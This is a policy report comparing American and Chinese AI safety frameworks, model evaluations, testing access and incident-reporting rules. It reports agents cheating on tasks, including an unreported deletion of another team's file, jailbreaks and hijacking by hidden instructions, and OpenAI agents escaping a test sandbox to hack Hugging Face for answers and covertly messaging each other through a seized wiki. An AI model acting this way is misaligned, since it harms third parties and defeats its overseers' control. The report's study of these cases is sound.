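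In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, made their own pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and research the risks of advanced AI. These pledges overlap heavily with the Seoul commitments but leave out the most demanding part, in which signatories agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to stop if they could not keep risks below them.

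American and Chinese developers differ more clearly in what they publish. At the end of 2025, the research organisation METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks for frontier risks, of which nine were American and none was Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish long reports of safety tests with their main releases. The closest Chinese equivalent comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that published a risk framework in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether models can copy themselves and whether agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tries out ways to reduce these risks.

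A published framework doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Google and xAI both have one, and their models had the two worst results in a recent test of cheating.

### Cheating

In December 2026, the American security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

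| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

American models cheated in between 0.8% and 62.8% of runs, and Google's models alone covered most of that range. The open-weight group included models from Nvidia and from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, so the Chinese developers did worse than the best American ones and better than the worst. The figures are imprecise, since the 95% range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large for any plausible error to explain.

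Britain's AI Security Institute also found cheating in its cyber security evaluations. It counted as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke explicit rules, and used another AI model to search the records for such actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are minimum estimates, because the AI model searching the records may have missed some cases. The rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, which came from different tasks and newer models.

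### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

DeepSeek's Chinese models did much worse than American ones in a US government test of resistance to misuse. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on that model were also 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

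Part of this gap may come from how CAISI ran the models. It used DeepSeek's downloadable weights instead of DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It could not do that with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, so their developers' filters may have blocked some requests. DeepSeek's models ran without such filters, so only their training could make them refuse. The Commerce Department also had an interest in the outcome. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

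The test is also more than a year old, and developers have since replaced all the models in it. CAISI's later public evaluations of Chinese models have mostly measured what the models can do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers the capability and cost of DeepSeek's newer flagship, and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain concentrated on hacking. A private audit of K3 by Anzen Research, a little-known group, found that misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of the audit's refusal figures reflected the hosting provider's filters as well as the model, so an observer could mistake a hosting company's decision for a property of Chinese AI.

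### Censorship

Political censorship is the most distinctively Chinese behaviour in these tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Outright refusal is only a small part of this, and it is easier to spot than a slanted answer, which readers may take for a neutral one. ChinaFile reports that when researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, it left fewer than 2% unanswered. More than 11% of its answers did not match either its own reasoning or the question.

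NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This may be because Moonshot concentrated on satisfying Chinese regulators, who mainly care about what people in China read. A Chinese-language newspaper in Malaysia might notice the censorship, but a Chilean tax office hardly would.

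Some users say that American companies restrict their models too. Yaqiu Wang, a free-speech researcher at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that this is a false equivalence, because American restrictions mostly aim at safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, while China's come from the state and allow no appeal. The two governments also define safety differently. Chinese law treats criticism of the political system as a security risk, so a Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is following what Beijing considers a safety rule. Most third countries would not want that rule, and it would not help prevent a cyber attack.

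### Which norms travel with a product

The safety practices that come with a model depend on who runs it.

| | Developer's own service | Another company's cloud | User's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets usage rules? | Developer | Cloud company, within the licence | Licence only |
| Who can watch for misuse? | Developer | Cloud company | User |
| Whose filters surround the model? | Developer's | Cloud company's or customer's | User's, if any |
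| Do refusals and political slant from training remain? | Yes | Yes, unless someone has altered the model | Until the user alters them |
| Who can withdraw access? | Developer | Cloud company | Nobody |

On its own service, a developer can spot a customer planning an attack and close the account. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that this has drawbacks, since the provider may see the user's requests and determined users can sometimes get round the controls. In the middle column, the customer gets a mixture. For example, a Brazilian company that uses DeepSeek through Amazon's cloud gets a model trained in China but run under Amazon's rules. If it used DeepSeek's own app, its data would go to China.

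Downloaded weights contain only what the model learned in training. In its paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an older version of GPT-4o, and as much better with the filters that DeepSeek runs around its service. People who download R1 don't get those filters. They also avoid much of the censorship, which operates mainly in the official app and website, though some of the slant comes from training and is hard to remove. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said it had altered to remove the censorship.

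Users can remove safety training in the same way. In 2023, researchers removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2, an American open-weight model, for less than $200. Doing this to a model as large as Kimi K3 would take far more hardware, but once one person has done it, others can copy the modified model.

Refusals can still be useful if they put off people who won't make the effort. Commey models this by assuming that an unrestricted release would lead to an amount m of misuse by casual attackers, and that built-in safeguards deter a share δ of it:

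remaining casual misuse = (1 − δ) × m

If safeguards deterred 40% of casual attackers, 60% of casual misuse would remain. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards and so are unaffected by them.

China's 2023 rules cover services to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to Chinese models run abroad. A ministry in Nairobi can run Qwen on its own servers without anyone filing it with Beijing or testing it against the 31 risks. Alibaba's training for the Chinese market may still affect how the model answers, but no Chinese regulator checks what the ministry does with it. American legal duties also fall mainly on the developer. California's law requires large developers to publish their risk assessments, which foreign customers can read, but it requires nothing of the ministry.

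### American against Chinese, or closed against open?

Comparing closed American models with open-weight Chinese ones can't show whether nationality or openness causes a difference in safety. An American open-weight model is a more useful comparison, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly when Gray Swan tested whether models could be hijacked by instructions hidden in material the agent was reading. Given up to 15 different tries, attackers succeeded against Nemotron 94.3% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If every try against a given model had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17% for Nemotron, 7% for Kimi and 0.2% for Gemini.

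Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November. In these tests, openness therefore explains weak resistance to attack better than nationality does, but the tests include few open-weight models, and a developer's skill and budget also matter. OpenAI's gpt-oss may be a counterexample. If CAISI's 8% jailbreak figure was a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would still be far below DeepSeek's 94%, so training can make an open-weight model much harder to jailbreak, at least until someone alters it.

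None of these results covers a closed Chinese service such as ByteDance's Doubao, so it is unclear whether a company that rents a Chinese model from its developer gets weaker protection against misuse than one that rents an American model.

Much of the recent switching has been from closed American models to open-weight Chinese ones, which changes both nationality and openness. A company that replaces Claude with a downloaded copy of Kimi loses Anthropic's monitoring, but it would also lose that by switching to Nemotron, an American open-weight model. Only the Chinese model would bring the political slant, and if Kimi K2 is a guide, the slant would appear mostly in Chinese.

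## Can evaluation standards spread across rival stacks?

An evaluation standard is an agreed way of testing AI models that lets people rely on results they did not produce themselves. It requires shared tests, access to the model, testers whom others trust, and governments or buyers willing to accept another country's results. A global split between American and Chinese suppliers would hardly affect the tests, but it could greatly weaken the other three.

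A test is mostly tasks and a method of marking them, so it can be shared across borders as easily as any other file. Developers in both countries already report scores on many of the same public benchmarks. The main exceptions are tests that would help an attacker, such as questions about making biological weapons. Testers keep these private and would be reluctant to give them to a rival power's laboratory.

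A tester's access to a model depends on the developer and, increasingly, on the developer's government. The alliances of the tester's own country can also affect whether others trust the results. A bank in Jakarta may believe a British report on a Chinese model, but the Chinese developer can reply that companies in the United States, Britain's closest ally, sell the competing product.

Countries can use the same test and still not recognize one another's results, because recognition is a political decision. About 30 countries, including the United States, India and Malaysia, accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria, a set of rules for testing the security of computer products. China adopted the same criteria as a national standard but never joined the recognition agreement, so a certificate from a Shanghai laboratory doesn't count in the United States, even if the laboratory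 ran the same test as an American one.

### One 5G standard, many bans

Governments disagreed over which companies should supply 5G equipment, but the equipment still followed a single technical standard, so a phone that uses Huawei's base stations in Bangkok can also use Ericsson's in Sydney. Standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India run the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standard. Engineers from companies such as Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm argue over each specification until they reach consensus. They finished the first full 5G standard in June 2018, about two months before Australia excluded Huawei.

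American restrictions did interfere with this work for a while. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they needed a licence to discuss technology with Huawei's staff in standards meetings, and some avoided doing so. In June 2020 the department changed its rules to allow such discussions.

3GPP survived the dispute because everyone in the industry needed it. Phones can't connect to a base station that departs from the standard, and manufacturers want to sell the same product worldwide. AI developers face much less of this pressure, since a model still works for its users if its developer ignores a British safety test. The nearest counterpart to 3GPP in AI is a joint committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, in which the American and Chinese standards bodies both take part. It has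 published a standard for how organisations manage AI, but none that limits how much a model may be able to help with a cyber attack.

The phone industry also agreed on security tests. Under the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme, which the GSMA launched in 2019, auditors inspect how a manufacturer develops its products. Accredited laboratories then run 3GPP's tests, which check, for example, whether equipment leaves unneeded network ports open. Every operator can use the same results, and both Chinese and European manufacturers have taken part. Huawei announced in 2020 that its base stations had passed, but Sweden still excluded the company that October.

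In *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade*, Huang, Deegan and colleagues compared how the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and India treated Huawei. The five governments had similar security concerns but adopted quite different policies. The researchers put required tests and certificates near the mild end of a scale that runs from leaving the market alone to blacklisting a company. A government can require testing instead of imposing a ban, but it doesn't have to accept the results.

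### Britain's Huawei testing centre

Britain made the most serious attempt to manage Huawei through testing. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei, but British security officials decided which products mattered, and its staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. At the end of 2020 it had 39 employees. They wrote 30 reports that year, including 24 on single products and five on networks as operators had built them, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year.

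One basic difficulty for the centre was confirming that the code it tested matched the software running on networks. Huawei supplied source code, which programmers can read, but a network runs a translated version that they can't easily read. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei provided proof that the two matched for eight product builds and promised the same for all official releases sold to British operators from that December.

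The testers mostly found careless engineering. In 2019 they discovered critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and the oversight board blamed particularly poor code. Huawei also relied on an old operating system that was losing mainstream support. Huawei and the operators dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. Huawei fixed the individual flaws the centre reported, but the oversight board saw "no overall improvement" that year in Huawei's engineering quality.

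Closer inspection made the HCSEC Oversight Board less confident. In 2017 it was still satisfied with the centre's assurance that the risks to national security were under control. A year later it could offer "only limited assurance", because testing had exposed new problems. It repeated that judgement in 2019, when it also ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post.

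Inspecting code could not settle the argument over a ban. It can show how well a company writes software, but much of the case against Huawei concerned what Beijing might order it to do in future. American restrictions on Huawei also hampered Britain's inspections. The chip rule of May 2020, which preceded Britain's ban, led the National Cyber Security Centre to fear that the testers could no longer give enough assurance about some products. The American blacklist also covered the testing centre, as part of Huawei UK, and this reduced the centre's output until Huawei moved it into a new company that November.

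Few countries could copy the Banbury arrangement for AI. Huawei accepted it because British operators bought a lot of its equipment, and no Chinese AI developer is known to have anything similar abroad.

### Ten members, three joint exercises

The main group of government AI testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

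The network's first joint exercise used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran it on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the testers met weekly and recorded choices such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, which let them discuss how these choices affected the results.

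Later exercises dealt more directly with safety. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, describes another that examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or misbehave in cyber security tasks. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both exercises. The published participant lists don't include the United States, although it remained a member.

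In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers only automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and these mostly measure what a model can do. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run one kind of test, but not on which scores should cause concern.

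The guidance does help with comparisons between American and Chinese models. It advises testers to mark all answers the same way but allows them to vary each model's instructions when they want to measure its best performance. A prompt that suits Claude might make Qwen look less capable than it is. Testers who adjust their methods should record each change so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

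Laboratories also need to agree on how many times to run a test. Britain's AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on its simulated corporate network, and the model completed the attack three times, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. A second laboratory could test the same model and get six successes out of ten, even if neither laboratory made a mistake. If one laboratory were in London and the other in Beijing, people might attribute the difference to politics.

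### China's testers

China has never belonged to the network, although it took part in the first AI safety summit in Britain in 2023. Its nearest counterpart to the other countries' institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and research bodies launched in February 2025. The association mainly represents its members abroad and seems to do little testing itself, but its members do more. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks. Chinese internet regulators also check public chatbots before launch, largely for forbidden content.

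Some of this work overlaps with Western testing. For example, both the Shanghai laboratory and AISI have tested whether models can copy themselves. The two sides could compare their technical work, starting with a model that either can download, such as Llama 3.1.

Access to models is less even. American and British testers can download most leading Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China, so Chinese testers can't easily examine the best American models even after their release. A third country would therefore have trouble getting an informed Chinese opinion on a closed American model. The World AI Cooperation Organization could eventually give Chinese tests a wider audience, but membership wouldn't give Chinese testers access to those models.

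### Foreign testers and Washington in 2026

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026 came while AISI was studying one of them. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find weaknesses, wrote on 9 June that the team had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 "within a few hours of access". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that two more days of work extended the jailbreak to some multi-step tasks. The licence requirement of 12 June covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The letter's wording was broad enough to cover foreign government testers too.

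The public record doesn't make clear whether AISI kept any access between 12 and 30 June, so it's uncertain whether the order interrupted a foreign test. If it did, the interruption was short. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI later published tests of Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

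Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests, and it didn't explain why. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. One official gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were among the models launched on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models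 from UK's AI Security*.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's government AI testers, perhaps the best funded in the world, lost and regained early access through informal requests to two companies, with no law or licence involved.

The EU waited longer. Its cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and after Anthropic had released the next version. According to The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that a British strategy relying on AISI's access for more than two years is "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest form of that argument, but it gives Britain no right to the next model.

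Washington has meanwhile improved its own access. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August, sources told CNBC that the government also had to approve the lists of partners who could use the most restricted models, though the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

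Other countries can't recognise evaluation results they never see. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that the national cyber director had told CAISI, the American testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The instruction can't have been absolute, because CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI in July. If it mainly covers American models, foreign buyers will get American government results for Chinese models but not for competing American ones.

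### Before release or after it

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but usually only after release. Testers need the developer's permission to examine a closed model, but with it they can start early enough to change the model. According to Ticong, Anthropic gave government researchers model versions from several stages of development, along with early safeguards and information about its internal security, and used their findings to improve its defences.

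| | Invited tester, closed model | Ordinary customer, closed model | Anyone, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can testing start? | Before release | At release | When the weights come out |
| Can the tester remove outside filters? | If the developer agrees | No | Yes |
| Can the tester confirm which version it has? | Only by trusting the developer | Only by trusting the developer | Yes, by checking the file |
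| Can the findings change the model before release? | Yes | No | No |

The third row shows the problem that Huawei's testers had with source code. With open weights, a tester in Nairobi can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file and confirm that a tester in London used the same file. Neither can do that with a closed model, which the developer may update or surround with different filters. A shared standard is therefore easier to build on open weights, and a country can check someone else's result without an alliance with the developer's government. But testing the original file reveals little about the altered copies that people make later.

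Kimi K3 was a partial exception to the timing problem, because the British and American institutes published their assessment after its online launch but before the release of its weights. However, this gap gave the institutes no power to delay the release. Other developers could leave a similar gap, preferably a longer one.

American policy reinforces the difference between the two kinds of model. The pre-release security review that the Trump administration discussed with technology companies in August would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

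### A country with few testers

Consider Ghana's health ministry, which isn't in the testing network and wants a chatbot that can answer questions about medicines in Twi. It can compare Kimi K3 with a closed American model by putting the same questions to both. If it rented the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 at an illustrative $3 an hour each, a week of testing would cost

64 × 168 × $3 ≈ $32,000

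The ministry could probably afford that, and would pay less if a hosting company already offered the model. Finding people who can design the test is harder. The Banbury centre needed 39 specialists for one company's equipment.

The ministry doesn't have to repeat everything the big institutes do. France's institute advises testers with few resources to start with the decision the result will inform, run a light test, and go deeper only if they find something, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute has published advice on testing a whole application instead of the model alone. Ghana could therefore rely on British results on hacking and spend its own money on doctors who check the answers in Twi, which no foreign institute is likely to do for it. It might still struggle to get others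 to accept its results, because the network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Ghana's cyber security agency can download a Chinese open-weight model and test what an attacker could do with it, though attackers get the same file on the same day. It can't test a restricted American model, even though a foreign government or a thief might use one against Ghana. It has to depend on the developer or on American and British officials for warnings, and in September 2026 even the British officials were waiting for access.

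## Would AI incidents be reported across rival stacks?

Few reports of AI failures would be shared between the two stacks, but at present few are shared widely within either. The main American and Chinese reporting rules don't cover most ordinary failures, and the best-documented incident of 2026 became public because two companies chose to publish it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If such harm was plausible but didn't happen, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

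Incident reports warn other users, and many reports together can reveal a common cause that no single victim would see. They also help regulators and courts hold suppliers to account. These purposes can conflict. A company will describe its mistakes more freely to an investigator who keeps them confidential, but a confidential report doesn't warn anyone else.

### The duties in force

| Channel | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | Status in December 2026 |
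|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | In force; enforceable since 2 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National regulators, usually within 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's frontier law | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | In force |
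| China's network incident rules | Operators of networks in mainland China | Serious network security incidents | Chinese regulators, within one to four hours | In force since November 2025 |
| China's vulnerability rule | Makers of software and network equipment | Security flaws in their products | The industry ministry, within 48 hours | In force since September 2021 |
| OECD common format | Nobody has to | Any AI incident or hazard | Whoever adopts the format | Voluntary |

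The EU's rule for the largest models is the broadest AI incident-reporting duty in force. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" causes serious harm to one person's health. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 would extend reporting to many more everyday failures, but the EU has delayed it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

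California's reporting duty is much narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four incident categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois have copied the definition.

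China has the shortest deadlines. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a serious incident, and most other companies have four. But the rules cover network failures, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, and would not normally cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Under China's 2023 rules, providers of AI services to the public in China must also report illegal content.

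### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agent ran on.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, whose staff had been testing how well two models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. They attacked from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

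OpenAI did not know this when it read Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

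The two companies took four days from the announcement to connect the attack to its source, even though they already did business with each other and both cooperated. An attack by a Chinese developer's agents could have taken much longer to trace if the developer had chosen not to contact the company attacked.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the act but future ones may not be. One uncertainty is whether the act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An internal research model that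 OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the hacking. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use. The case for a duty to report would have been weaker if only the internal model had been involved.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The public learned of this months later from Reuters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

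OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had access to records from only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* observes that everything the public knows about the attack depends on what two companies were willing to disclose. Other companies may now hesitate to publish as much, because California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). But the suit serves the third purpose of reporting, holding suppliers to account.

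The investigation involved both stacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

### China's 48-hour rule

A strong national reporting duty can make foreigners less safe if the government that receives the reports also hacks other countries. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Writing a fix often takes weeks, so the ministry can know about a flaw long before users can protect themselves.

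The rule also bans anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software may still tell Microsoft. The 48-hour duty applies to makers, while the rule only encourages independent researchers to inform the government.

In practice, researchers face stronger pressure than that. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by millions of systems, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as is normal international practice. China's industry ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

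Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the flaws it receives with bodies that include a part of China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits but doesn't prove that the rule was the cause, because hackers can find flaws without the ministry's help. Microsoft has continued to credit Chinese researchers in its security updates, but it is unclear whether foreign companies now receive fewer reports from China, because nobody can count the reports that researchers decided not to send.

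The agents that attacked Hugging Face also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI used to store software. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer, the developer could have told JFrog about those flaws, but it probably could not have given Hugging Face the details before JFrog published a fix. It could still have told Hugging Face about the holes in Hugging Face's own software, so the rule would have limited disclosure without preventing it.

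### A dosing error in Penang

Suppose a hospital in Penang, Malaysia, uses an AI model to turn doctors' notes into instructions for patients in Malay. Methotrexate, an arthritis drug, is safe for many people when taken once a week but can kill them if taken every day. The model occasionally writes "once a day" instead of "once a week". Two patients become seriously ill before a pharmacist notices the pattern.

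| | American hosted model | Chinese hosted model | Chinese open weights, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice? | The pharmacist | The pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| Whom would the hospital probably tell? | Malaysian health officials and the developer | Malaysian health officials and the developer | Malaysian health officials |
| Must the developer tell its home government? | No | Probably not | No |
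| Must the developer tell the EU? | Arguably, if the model is on sale there | Arguably, if the model is on sale there | Arguably, but it may never learn of the error |
| Where would the report stop? | With the developer, or in Brussels | With the developer, or in Brussels | In Malaysia |
| Who could correct the model? | The developer, for every customer | The developer, for every customer | Each user, for its own copy |

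The result would be almost the same with an American or a Chinese hosted model. Neither developer would be likely to spot the error on its own, because an instruction to take a pill every day would not normally trigger software that searches for misuse. California's law would not apply, since a mistranslation is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. China's network rules would not apply either, because nobody had attacked or disabled a network. The EU's definition does not say where the harm must happen, so a lawyer could argue that the AI Office should be told about two patients in Penang. But the AI Office would have no duty to tell hospitals in Malaysia.

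Running the weights locally makes a bigger difference, because the developer has no contract with the hospital and may not know the hospital uses its model. A hospital in Jakarta running the same weights would keep making the same mistake, and a corrected version would help only those who installed it. American open weights would have the same problem. But an investigator could at least reproduce the error from the hospital's own copy.

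### Split channels or missing reports?

A simple calculation suggests that missing reports do more damage than split channels. Suppose 40 hospitals use the model, each produces 50 sets of instructions a day, and one set in 10,000 contains the error. An official who needs three reports to recognise a pattern would wait on average

days = 3 ÷ (40 × 50 × 0.0001 × share of errors reported to that official)

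If every hospital reports every error to the same place, this takes 15 days. If half the hospitals report to one bloc and half to another, each bloc needs 30 days. If all 40 hospitals report to the same place but report only 5% of errors, it takes 300 days. The numbers are invented, but splitting reports evenly between two blocs can only double the wait, while weak reporting can multiply it many times.

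After a political split, everyone who rents a particular model would still deal with the same developer, so reports of that model's faults might not be divided. The split would do more to hinder the sharing of lessons that apply to every developer, such as how agents escape from a test. Publishing those lessons avoids the problem, since an engineer in Beijing can read OpenAI's technical report as easily as one in London.

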